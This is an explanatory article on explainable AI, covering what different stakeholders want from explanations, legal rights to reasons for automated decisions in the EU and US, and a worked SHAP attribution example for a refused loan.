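# What different stakeholders require when they ask for explainable AI

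## Who asks for explanations of AI, and what they ask for

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research and practice that tries to make the behaviour of artificial intelligence systems understandable to people. The need arises mainly with machine learning, where a computer program called a model learns statistical patterns from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a model can predict well even when people can't follow how it gets from input to output, which is why it is called a black box.

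*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) traces the problem to the expert systems of the late 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned with symbolic rules in fields such as medicine and geology. An expert system could print a trace of its reasoning, but developers often found the traces hard to interpret, and the specialists who were meant to use the programs did not recognise the reasoning. Even then, the two groups wanted explanations for different purposes, because developers needed them for testing and users wanted grounds for trusting the output.

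Suppose a bank refuses a loan application because of a score from a machine learning model. The applicant asks why she was refused and what she could do about it. The loan officer who has to sign the refusal asks whether to rely on the score or override it. A data scientist at the bank asks whether the model has learned to use information it shouldn't. The regulator asks for records that would reveal unlawful treatment of some group of applicants. An academic researcher wants to know what models of this type learn in general, and may have no interest in this applicant. A campaign group asks why the bank uses the system at all and what the bank counts as success.

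Lists of stakeholders and their questions recur in the technical literature. In *GFGE* (2026), a framework for combining explanation methods, developers inspect data or model structure, domain experts compare a prediction with knowledge from their field, and affected users ask why an outcome occurred or what could change it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2021), engineers' questions include what the model's objective function is (the quantity that training tries to improve) and which data the developers tested it on, while ethicists' questions include whether people have a right to challenge the decision.

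Even the credit applicant's "why" is ambiguous. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. Explaining the model addresses the first question. If the model predicts default from convenient proxies, though, that explanation may not answer the second, which is about the person's finances and the world.

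### The vocabulary

Explainability is how well a given person can understand a system's behaviour for a given purpose. A printout that explains a model to a statistician may explain nothing to a loan applicant. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its outputs, such as a points table that adds ten for steady employment and subtracts twenty for a missed payment. Transparency is disclosure of facts about a system, such as its purpose, data, training and test results. A bank can disclose these facts about a model that nobody can interpret, or keep an interpretable model secret.

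A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the refusal of a loan. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs, for instance that existing debt usually outweighs income. If the model is unreadable, either kind has to be post-hoc, meaning a separate method computes it after training. Two post-hoc forms are common in discussions of lending. A feature attribution estimates how much each input raised or lowered the score. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as 200 dollars more income.

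An explanation can be wrong because the method that produces it is separate from the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Martens and colleagues give the example of an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the credit model does not use it, so an applicant who acted on the explanation would waste her time.

Requests for explanation also differ in the form of the question. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) distinguish "why", "why not", "what if", "how to be" and "how to still be" questions. In the loan case, an applicant who asks a "how to be" question wants to know which changes would bring an approval. Someone who already has an approval but expects a pay cut might ask a "how to still be" question to learn how much income she can lose before the decision changes.

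None of this vocabulary is settled. Preece and colleagues observed that people who study the theory of neural networks tend to write "interpretability", that developers use both "explainability" and "interpretability", and that people concerned with ethics add "intelligibility" and "legibility". A British parliamentary committee heard so many usages from its expert witnesses that it chose "intelligibility" to cover the whole subject. "Transparency" is the word most likely to mislead, because it can mean that an organisation publishes facts, but computer scientists also use it for explanations that draw on a model's inner workings.

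### A demand in four parts

At the 2020 Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy, the digital rights organisations Panoptykon Foundation and Access Now held a session on what they called the black box argument. According to this argument, nobody can explain the logic of the most effective AI systems, and insisting on explanations would stall progress. The speakers listed on the session's page, the Internet Governance Forum's *Aiming for AI explainability* (2020), were Reuben Binns of Oxford University, previously at the British data protection regulator; Philip Dawson of the company Element AI; Timnit Gebru of Google's ethical AI team; and Hong Qu of AI Blindspot.

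In its summary the Panoptykon Foundation (2021) noted that scientists use "explainability" for a feature of a model that clarifies its inner working. The session used the word more broadly, for a set of demands that researchers, data scientists and civil society organisations make in order to increase accountability:

- individual decisions that people can interpret;
- a model that people can interpret;
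- transparency about the system's purpose, its input data, its training methods and the key decisions its developers took during training;
- available documentation, including the results of tests of robustness and other key features.

Explanation methods can describe a model and its decisions, but they cannot recover from a finished model why the bank bought it or whose records the developers left out. Someone at the provider (the organisation that develops the system) or the deployer (here, the bank) has to record and release this information. Much of this demand therefore falls on organisations, and better algorithms would not meet it.

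The summary also warns that explainability is only one of the demands that advocates of responsible AI make, and that nobody should treat it as a goal in itself. The speakers argued that affected people often care less about the model than about which data the system uses, who may see those data, what types of decision it produces and how to challenge them. An accurate explanation of a score is of little use to an applicant who cannot contest the refusal. The Panoptykon Foundation's summary records a discussion among invited speakers, so it is good evidence of what part of civil society wants but weaker evidence of what loan applicants want.

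### Two ways of sorting the people who ask

Preece and colleagues grouped people by why they ask for explanations. Developers want quality assurance, which includes testing, debugging and robustness. Theorists want to advance the understanding of AI, particularly deep neural networks. Ethicists, a group that includes policymakers, lawyers, journalists and critics, want assurance of fairness and accountability. Users need to decide whether to act on an output, or to justify having acted on it.

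Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, sorted people into five classes by their relation to the system: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The people involved in the refused loan are grouped differently under the two schemes.

| Person | Preece and colleagues | Langer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | User | Affected party |
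| Loan officer | User | User |
| Manager who chose the system | User | Deployer |
| Data scientist | Developer | Developer |
| Regulator | Ethicist | Regulator |
| Academic researcher | Theorist | No class of their own |
| Campaign group | Ethicist | No class of their own; regulator is closest |

Where a classification of stakeholders places the loan applicant matters most. Preece and colleagues give the example of an insurance company and count the employee who operates the tool, the company's director and the client all as users, though they add that people subject to a decision might belong with the ethicists, depending on how much power they feel they have over its effects. Langer and colleagues put the client in a separate group, which seems better for the loan case. The loan officer wants a usable tool and a sense of when to trust it, while the applicant wants fair treatment and cannot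 switch the tool off. An explanation designed for "the user" could therefore serve the officer well without addressing the applicant's needs.

Neither scheme has an obvious category for organisations that speak for others. Langer and colleagues concede that their classes come mainly from computer science and may leave people out. Other lists are broader. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) includes advocacy groups, along with verification and insurance bodies. Winikoff and colleagues describe the transparency standard IEEE P7001 as having separate groups for bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

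Preece and colleagues also tried to match stakeholder groups to explanation methods, using software engineering's distinction between verification ("building the system right") and validation ("building the right system"). They suggested that developers and theorists lean towards verification and want explanations tied to a model's internals, while users and ethicists lean towards validation and get more from post-hoc explanations, especially examples. They admitted that this risked overgeneralising.

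As a remedy, they proposed a single layered explanation that each recipient could unpack as far as needed. In their example, a wildlife monitoring system labels a photograph "gorilla". The bottom layer, for developers and theorists, is a map of the parts of the image that counted most towards the label. The middle layer connects those parts to recognisable features of gorillas. The top layer, for users and ethicists, gives examples showing that the system does not label images of humans as gorillas. The design is attractive because the layers refer to one another, so every recipient gets an explanation connected to the model. But the explanation still starts from the model's outputs, so no layer would tell a campaign group why anyone built the system.

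### From an explanation to a satisfied need

Langer and colleagues describe the steps that must succeed for an explanation to help a stakeholder. An explanation method produces information, a person engages with it and understands the system better, and that understanding satisfies some need. The context, such as time pressure or the stakes, affects how well one step leads to the next. Sorting stakeholders into groups does not show that these steps succeed for any of them.

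An explanation can fail the refused applicant in several ways. It may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. It may be accurate but consist of a hundred weighted variables that she cannot interpret. Or she may understand that her short employment history led to the refusal, but be unable to do anything about it. A developer who checks only that the explanation method ran correctly would notice none of these failures.

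The same model distinguishes two ways a need can be satisfied. A person may want a system to be fair, and may also want to be able to tell whether it is. Langer and colleagues call the first substantial satisfaction and the second epistemic satisfaction. Explanations contribute directly to epistemic satisfaction, but their effect on substantial satisfaction is often indirect, because somebody has to act on what the explanation reveals. An explanation can even increase epistemic satisfaction while reducing substantial satisfaction. For example, a user who learns where a system fails can better judge how far to trust it, but may well trust it less.

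Stakeholders' needs can also conflict. A candidate who fails a recruitment test may reasonably want to know why, but a detailed answer could help later candidates game the test. In an experiment that Langer and colleagues describe, extra information about an automated personnel selection system made the process seem more transparent but made people less willing to accept it. A regulator might count that as a success even if the company deploying the system did not.

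A review by Langer and colleagues found little evidence on whether the chain holds. They collected more than 100 peer-reviewed publications and sorted them by nearly thirty needs that explanations are supposed to serve, from accountability to usability. Most of the publications only asserted the benefit. For trust, the most frequently mentioned need, the review cites 67 publications without any empirical investigation and 11 with one. Of those 11, two found a positive effect, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. For safety and robustness, the review cites only assertions. The search looked for publications that present explainability as indispensable, so it probably over-represents enthusiasts, and it reflects the field as it stood around 2020.

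### What people say when researchers ask them

*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a closed, day-long workshop that the researchers held with the Partnership on AI to find out what stakeholders want. The Partnership is a research organisation whose partners include technology companies, civil society groups and universities. The 33 participants came from five countries. Fifteen worked in machine learning development, nine were policymakers, six were legal experts and three were designers. The organisers mixed the professions in small groups and asked each group to agree on a definition of explainability.

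The groups produced several definitions, all of which mentioned the context, the stakeholder, the goal of the interaction and the need to condense the model into something digestible. One policymaker called the technical community's definition "unsettling" because it focused on exposing a model's internals without a clear objective. Bhatt and colleagues write that this approach fails to capture "what is being explained, to whom, and for what reason". The complaint fits their broader conclusion that explanation methods were mostly helping developers inside companies debug models. Everyone at the workshop attended as a professional. Participants discussed how a rejected rental applicant might fare, but no group of rejected applicants took part.

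Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have widened the range of questions people ask. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders’ Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people who develop or use these models in and around ten private organisations. The interviewees included engineers, designers, product managers, legal staff and end-users. They generally thought explainability was about the model, while transparency covered much more, including training data, code and reports about other companies in the supply chain.

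Just over half of them (53%) mentioned wanting to know the design decisions behind a language model, and 47% wanted to know why the system produced an output. Smaller shares mentioned basic explanations of the technology (24%), the model's limits (22%), how customer data is handled (20%) and disclosure that a language model had written the text (18%). Only 2% mentioned fairness measurements, and another 2% mentioned the model's confidence in each output.

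Those last figures count what people happened to mention, so they are not evidence of indifference. Balayn and colleagues found that several deployers could not ask about harms because they did not know which to expect. Most interviewees used "transparency", "explainability" and "accountability" loosely until the interviewer pressed them, and one believed that a transparent system necessarily produces fair outputs. The researchers concluded that regulators cannot derive disclosure duties from stakeholders' stated needs alone. This is a serious problem for any approach that starts by asking people what they want, though asking is still worthwhile.

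In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build with it and 56 policymakers to rate 13 transparency features. The survey ran from October 2025 to April 2026. All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy. Builders were more likely than end-users to want to understand how a system works, and policymakers were the most likely to want to know that an output came from AI.

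The groups differed more in what they felt they were getting. Only 28% of end-users thought that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Smith and colleagues also rescaled importance to 0–100 and subtracted the percentage of people who reported a feature as available. The average shortfall was about 35 points for end-users and less than 20 for builders. Because availability was self-reported, some of the shortfall may reflect features that exist but that end-users never found, though the result for them is much the same.

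### People change roles

One person can hold several of the roles that these groupings separate. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems, and all but two had worked in more than one role. A developer might speak as a former end-user in one answer and as a trainer in the next. The researchers concluded that roles, which are fluid, were a better guide than stakeholder groups to what someone needs explained.

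Their interviewees also wanted explanations less than the field tends to assume. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Many preferred to try the system on different cases or to find an engineer they trusted, though a refused applicant usually has no engineer to ask. They asked about the data at least as often as about how the model worked. Some wanted an explanation chiefly because they had to pass it on to somebody else, such as a commander. The sample is small and consists of mid-career and senior people with postgraduate degrees whom the researchers found through professional contacts.

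The larger survey by Smith and colleagues also suggests that people's tasks seem to have mattered at least as much as their job titles. In a low-stakes task, 12% of end-users put information about a system's limits among their three most useful features, compared with 44% when the task was a health question. Builders asked for more information about governance, such as audits and training data, when they had to choose between models. Policymakers who had to judge a chatbot's answer about policy made much the same choices as they had in the low-stakes task.

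*Beyond expertise and roles* (2021) extends this argument with a framework that describes what people know separately from what they need. For example, a data scientist whose own mortgage application is rejected has a developer's knowledge but an applicant's need. Classifying her as a developer would lead to the wrong explanation.

For the refused loan, the following are roles that one person may combine or move between.

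| Who asks | Question | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did the bank refuse me, what could I change, and how do I contest it? | The reasons that actually drove this decision, a change within the applicant's reach, and a route to someone who can reverse the refusal. The law in some places requires part of this. |
| Loan officer | Should I rely on this score or override it? | A local explanation in lending terms, the model's confidence, and the kinds of case in which it tends to fail |
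| Data scientist | Has the model learned something it should ignore? | Local and global explanations faithful enough to debug with, plus access to the training data and the errors |
| Bank manager | Can we defend using this system, and will staff accept it? | The provider's documentation and test results on applicants like the bank's own |
| Regulator | Does the bank treat applicants lawfully, and who answers for mistakes? | Records that the regulator can check independently, including results for different groups of applicants |
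| Academic researcher | What do models of this type learn, and why? | Enough access to the model and data to run and repeat experiments |
| Campaign group | What is the system for, and whom does it affect? | A public statement of purpose and success criteria, with evidence of the system's effects |

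## Reasons for an individual decision in law

A refused loan applicant has legal rights to reasons in both the European Union and the United States, but the laws differ in what a bank must tell her, when, and in which cases. The laws also rest on the disputed moral claim that institutions owe reasons to the people they make decisions about.

### Why a person might be owed reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends that claim in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Her argument starts from an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent her own interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. This interest covers both planning for future decisions and responding to past ones. An applicant who knows that missed payments count heavily can plan, for instance by clearing her arrears before she applies. If she is refused and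 knows the grounds, she can spot a mistake or an unfair rule and hold the bank to account. Vredenburgh thinks people need to know both which rule produced a decision and what justifies that rule. Most people can't avoid institutions that keep their rules hidden, because they need credit, work or public services.

Other writers suggest that the applicant needs someone with the authority to reconsider her case more than she needs an explanation. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to explanation may give people only the illusion of a remedy because most lack the time and expertise to use the information they receive. The Panoptykon Foundation's speakers made a similar point about ways to challenge a decision.

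Whether a rejected loan applicant can contest the decision without an explanation depends on how the appeal works. If a loan officer reconsiders the whole application from scratch, she can win without knowing why the model refused her. If the bank only checks for mistakes, she has to point to one, which requires knowing which facts the bank relied on and how they affected the result. An explanation is useful even where there is no appeal, because she can still change her plans. The lack of an appeal is therefore a good reason to add one, but a weak reason to drop the explanation.

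### The General Data Protection Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, governs the use of personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask an organisation whether it makes such decisions about them and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that a French law of 1978 had already barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone, and that an EU directive generalised the rule in 1995.

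Article 22 still allows an organisation to automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

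Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. If the loan officer weighs the score against the rest of the file, the refusal falls outside Article 22, and the bank's clearest duty to explain the logic no longer applies. European data protection authorities tried to limit this in 2017 by advising that human involvement must be meaningful, so a reviewer who approves every score does not count. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, went further in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held, as Rijo explains, that an agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency can then owe the applicant an explanation even though the bank sent the refusal.

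Scholars argued for years over whether the regulation gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would effectively create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general, which an organisation can give before making any decision, from the reasons for a particular decision, which it can give only afterwards.

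Wachter and her co-authors argued mainly from the text of the GDPR. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. The binding safeguards in Article 22 include human intervention, a chance to express a view and a chance to contest the decision, but not an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) repeats the wording of the articles on what organisations must tell people when collecting their data, before any decision exists. Wachter and her co-authors concluded that Article 15(1)(h) requires only a general account of how the system works.

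Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who receives it, and that a person must understand a decision to contest it. The textual argument was strong for Article 22 but weaker for Article 15, because a person can make an access request before or after a decision.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

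The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of this dispute on 27 February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer the contract because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated process to rate her credit standing as insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that her credit score was in fact good. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the case went through several bodies.

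An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by failing to give a woman meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision about her, or at least by failing to explain adequately why it could not. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the court responsible for enforcement did not know what the company had to do in practice, so it asked the Court of Justice.

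The Court looked at the wording, context and purpose of Article 15(1)(h). The language versions of the GDPR describe "meaningful information" differently, and the Court treated their meanings as complementary. It concluded from the surrounding articles that the information must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. It gave the most weight to the purpose, which is to let people use their rights under Article 22 to express a view and contest the decision. They can't do that without understanding the decision. The Court therefore held that Article 15(1)(h) contains a right to an explanation, which is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued eight years earlier.

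The company has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. A general account of how credit scoring works would not be enough. On a natural reading, a plausible explanation that did not match the model would not be enough either, which matters for companies that rely on post-hoc explanations.

Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy the duty either, because a customer who received the full scoring formula would still not know whether her address or her payment history had led to the refusal. The Court also rejected a detailed description of every step, since that would be no more concise or intelligible than the formula.

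The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that one suitable way to explain a decision is to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as "with two more years at your current address, you would have passed". *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* presents this as part of what the customer must be able to understand, but the Court's press release says only that it "could in particular be appropriate". Under that wording, a company could probably comply with another form of explanation if it was equally clear.

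#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its scoring logic was a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that data protection is not an absolute right and that a company may have secrets worth protecting. But the company can't decide for itself what to withhold. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The commentary stresses that the weighing must not leave the customer with no information at all.

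*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* calls the ruling a first step, because consumers still have no automatic right to learn how an agency weights their data. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the customer has to wait for a decision from an authority that may have little time or technical expertise. But such conflicts may be rarer than companies fear, because a short statement of what would have changed one person's result reveals much less than the scoring formula itself.

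National courts and regulators now have to work out the details. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation. The law firm CMS writes that the Dutch data protection authority planned to issue further guidance on the right to explanation in 2026.

#### When a loan officer takes part

The judgment helps less when a person has a real say in the decision. For consumer loans other than mortgages, the EU has partly closed this gap with the new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. Its Article 18 covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing,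 express a view, and ask the lender to review the decision. A lender that rejects an application must also tell the consumer that it used automated processing, which she might otherwise never learn.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, provides another right to explanation. It applies when a deployer, such as a bank, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, education and access to public benefits. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

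Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human takes part. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the person asks the deployer for the explanation and has no claim against the provider. The provider's job is to give the deployer the information it needs. This suits the applicant, who knows her bank but probably doesn't know who built its model. But the explanations could be weak if the bank does not understand the model it bought.

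The right has several limits:

- It does not cover systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the electricity supply.
- EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It may therefore add little for consumer loans now that the Consumer Credit Directive applies.
- It sets no deadline for an answer and gives the person no right to have the decision reviewed.
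- It requires the "main elements" of the decision, which is vaguer than the Court's demand in *Dun & Bradstreet* for an account of which personal data the company used and how.

#### Whether the EU postponed Article 86

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but Article 86 kept its original date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III from that date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation amends no article between Articles 77 and 95. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, likewise writes that duties the amendment does not specifically address keep their dates.

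Article 86 formally applies already, but it depends on rules that do not yet apply. It covers only decisions that use a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in the postponed Section 1. A bank can therefore argue that no credit model will be high-risk in law until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which the EU did not postpone. The bank probably has the better argument, because Article 6 exempts some of the systems listed in Annex III, and identifying them requires applying Article 6.

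Even if the applicant won that argument, two duties that support the right would not yet apply, because they are also in the postponed sections. These are the provider's duty to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output and the deployer's duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them.

The delay may be much longer for older systems. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, one unit on the market before that date exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A bank that buys a credit model in 2027 and keeps its design unchanged could therefore refuse requests under Article 86 well beyond that year. Providers and deployers of systems intended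 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Drivers, couriers and other platform workers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions affecting drivers' work, the largest fine so far for automated decisions under the GDPR. According to the European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the decision followed complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

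The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts after flagging possible fraud, and had temporarily or permanently deactivated accounts with low customer ratings. Drivers can't earn money through Uber without an account. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, these counted as automated decisions because no human had intervened. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has since stopped the violations.

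Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many drivers the case concerns.

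The fine was based on Article 22, on automated decisions, and Article 13, on what organisations must tell people when they collect their data. The case is therefore stronger evidence that regulators will punish organisations for making decisions without human involvement than that they will punish poor explanations. A driver who was told clearly why the software had blocked him could still have had a valid complaint.

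The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives such workers more specific rights. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, including the self-employed. They have the right to a plain-language explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and to a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons behind it.

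A platform that restricts, suspends or terminates a worker's account, or refuses payment for work, must give the worker written reasons without being asked, by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. If the Dutch authority's findings are right, Uber's old practice would have broken that rule regardless of what the company told its drivers.

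### The American adverse action notice

In the United States, the main duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. If she does, the lender has 30 days to reply. The same duty applies whether a model, a loan officer or both made the decision.

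Regulation B requires the lender's reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. It is not enough for the lender to cite its internal policies or state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

Even a compliant notice can give very little detail. According to the same commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." The applicant learns where to look for errors but not how much longer she would have to stay at her address, which the explanation suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet* would tell her. The Act also doesn't entitle her to have a person review the refusal. If the lender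 relied on a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her obtain the report and dispute mistakes in it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in 2022 guidance (Circular 2022-03) that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and that a model's opacity was no defence. It also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which may not be possible for some models. This came close to barring lenders from using black-box models for credit decisions unless they can check the explanations.

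The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not amend the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific and accurate principal reasons, which seems hard to do with a model they cannot explain. Lenders lost an official statement of how the Bureau would apply this duty to machine learning, and applicants lost a sign that the Bureau intended to enforce it.

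Some states are adding their own duties. Rijo notes that California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027. But the United Kingdom has loosened its version of the GDPR. Since February 2026, it has permitted most significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits on the use of sensitive data.

### How the laws compare

| Law | Trigger | What the organisation must explain | Timing | Right to challenge |
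|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A significant decision by automated means alone, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Which personal data it used and how, in an intelligible form | On request, normally within one month | Human intervention and a chance to contest, if the organisation relied on contract or consent |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing | On request | Review of the assessment and decision |
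| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a high-risk system in Annex III | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no deadline; probably of little use before December 2027 | None in the article itself |
| Platform Work Directive | A decision about a platform worker that an automated system takes or supports | The decision, with written reasons for the most serious ones | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect; other explanations on request | Review, with a reply within two weeks |
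| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit or other adverse action, automated or not | The specific principal reasons | Usually within 30 days, or on request after a notice | None in the Act itself |

The American duty has the simplest trigger, because the lender has to contact the applicant first and she does not have to find out whether software made the decision. Under the GDPR, she has to know enough to ask, and the organisation can answer that a human made the decision. If her request succeeds, though, she should get a much fuller explanation than the few words that satisfy Regulation B. The Platform Work Directive requires a statement of reasons without a request and adds a right to review, but only for one group of workers.

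These laws mostly cover only half of what Vredenburgh thinks people are owed. They require an organisation to describe what led to a decision, but generally not to justify using those factors. Under the commentary on Regulation B, for example, a lender that refuses a loan because of the age of the applicant's car has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with her ability to repay.

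## How the reasons for one decision are produced, and whether people can use them

When a bank must explain why it refused an applicant, how it finds the reasons depends on its model. If the model is a points table, an employee can read the reasons from it. If the model is a black box, the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, usually a feature attribution or a counterfactual. If it is a language model, the bank can also prompt it to explain the decision. These methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and even an accurate reason may be useless to the applicant.

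### Sharing out the blame for a low score

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is one of the most widely used attribution methods. It relies on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. In a credit model, the players are the facts about the applicant, and the winnings are the gap between her score and a reference applicant's score.

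Suppose a lender accepts scores of 580 and above, and its model uses only income and missed payments. An applicant with a low income and one missed payment scores 540. The model gives these scores to her and to people who differ from her in one or both facts:

| Income | No missed payment | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 620 | 540 |
| Average | 650 | 600 |
| High | 700 | 660 |

The reference applicant has an average income and no missed payment, and scores 650. The actual applicant scores 540, which is 110 points lower. To divide the 110 points between her income and her missed payment, the method starts with the reference applicant's facts and replaces them with hers one at a time, in every possible order. If income changes first, the score falls from 650 to 620, a loss of 30. If income changes after the missed payment, the score falls from 600 to 540, a loss of 60. The attribution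 for income is the average of the two changes, −45. For the missed payment, the losses are 50 and 80, so its attribution is −65, and the two attributions add up to the full −110.

With *n* features, the attribution for feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all features and *S* is any set of features that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's score for someone who has the applicant's values for the features in *S* and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The term in square brackets is therefore the change in score from adding *i* to *S*. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

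This formula does not include the lender's cut-off, so the attributions explain the score but not what would have reversed the decision. The applicant would have scored 600 with an average income and 620 without the missed payment. With a cut-off of 580, either change would have won acceptance. With a cut-off of 610, only removing the missed payment would have worked, and with a cut-off of 630, neither change alone would have been enough. The attributions are −45 and −65 in all three cases.

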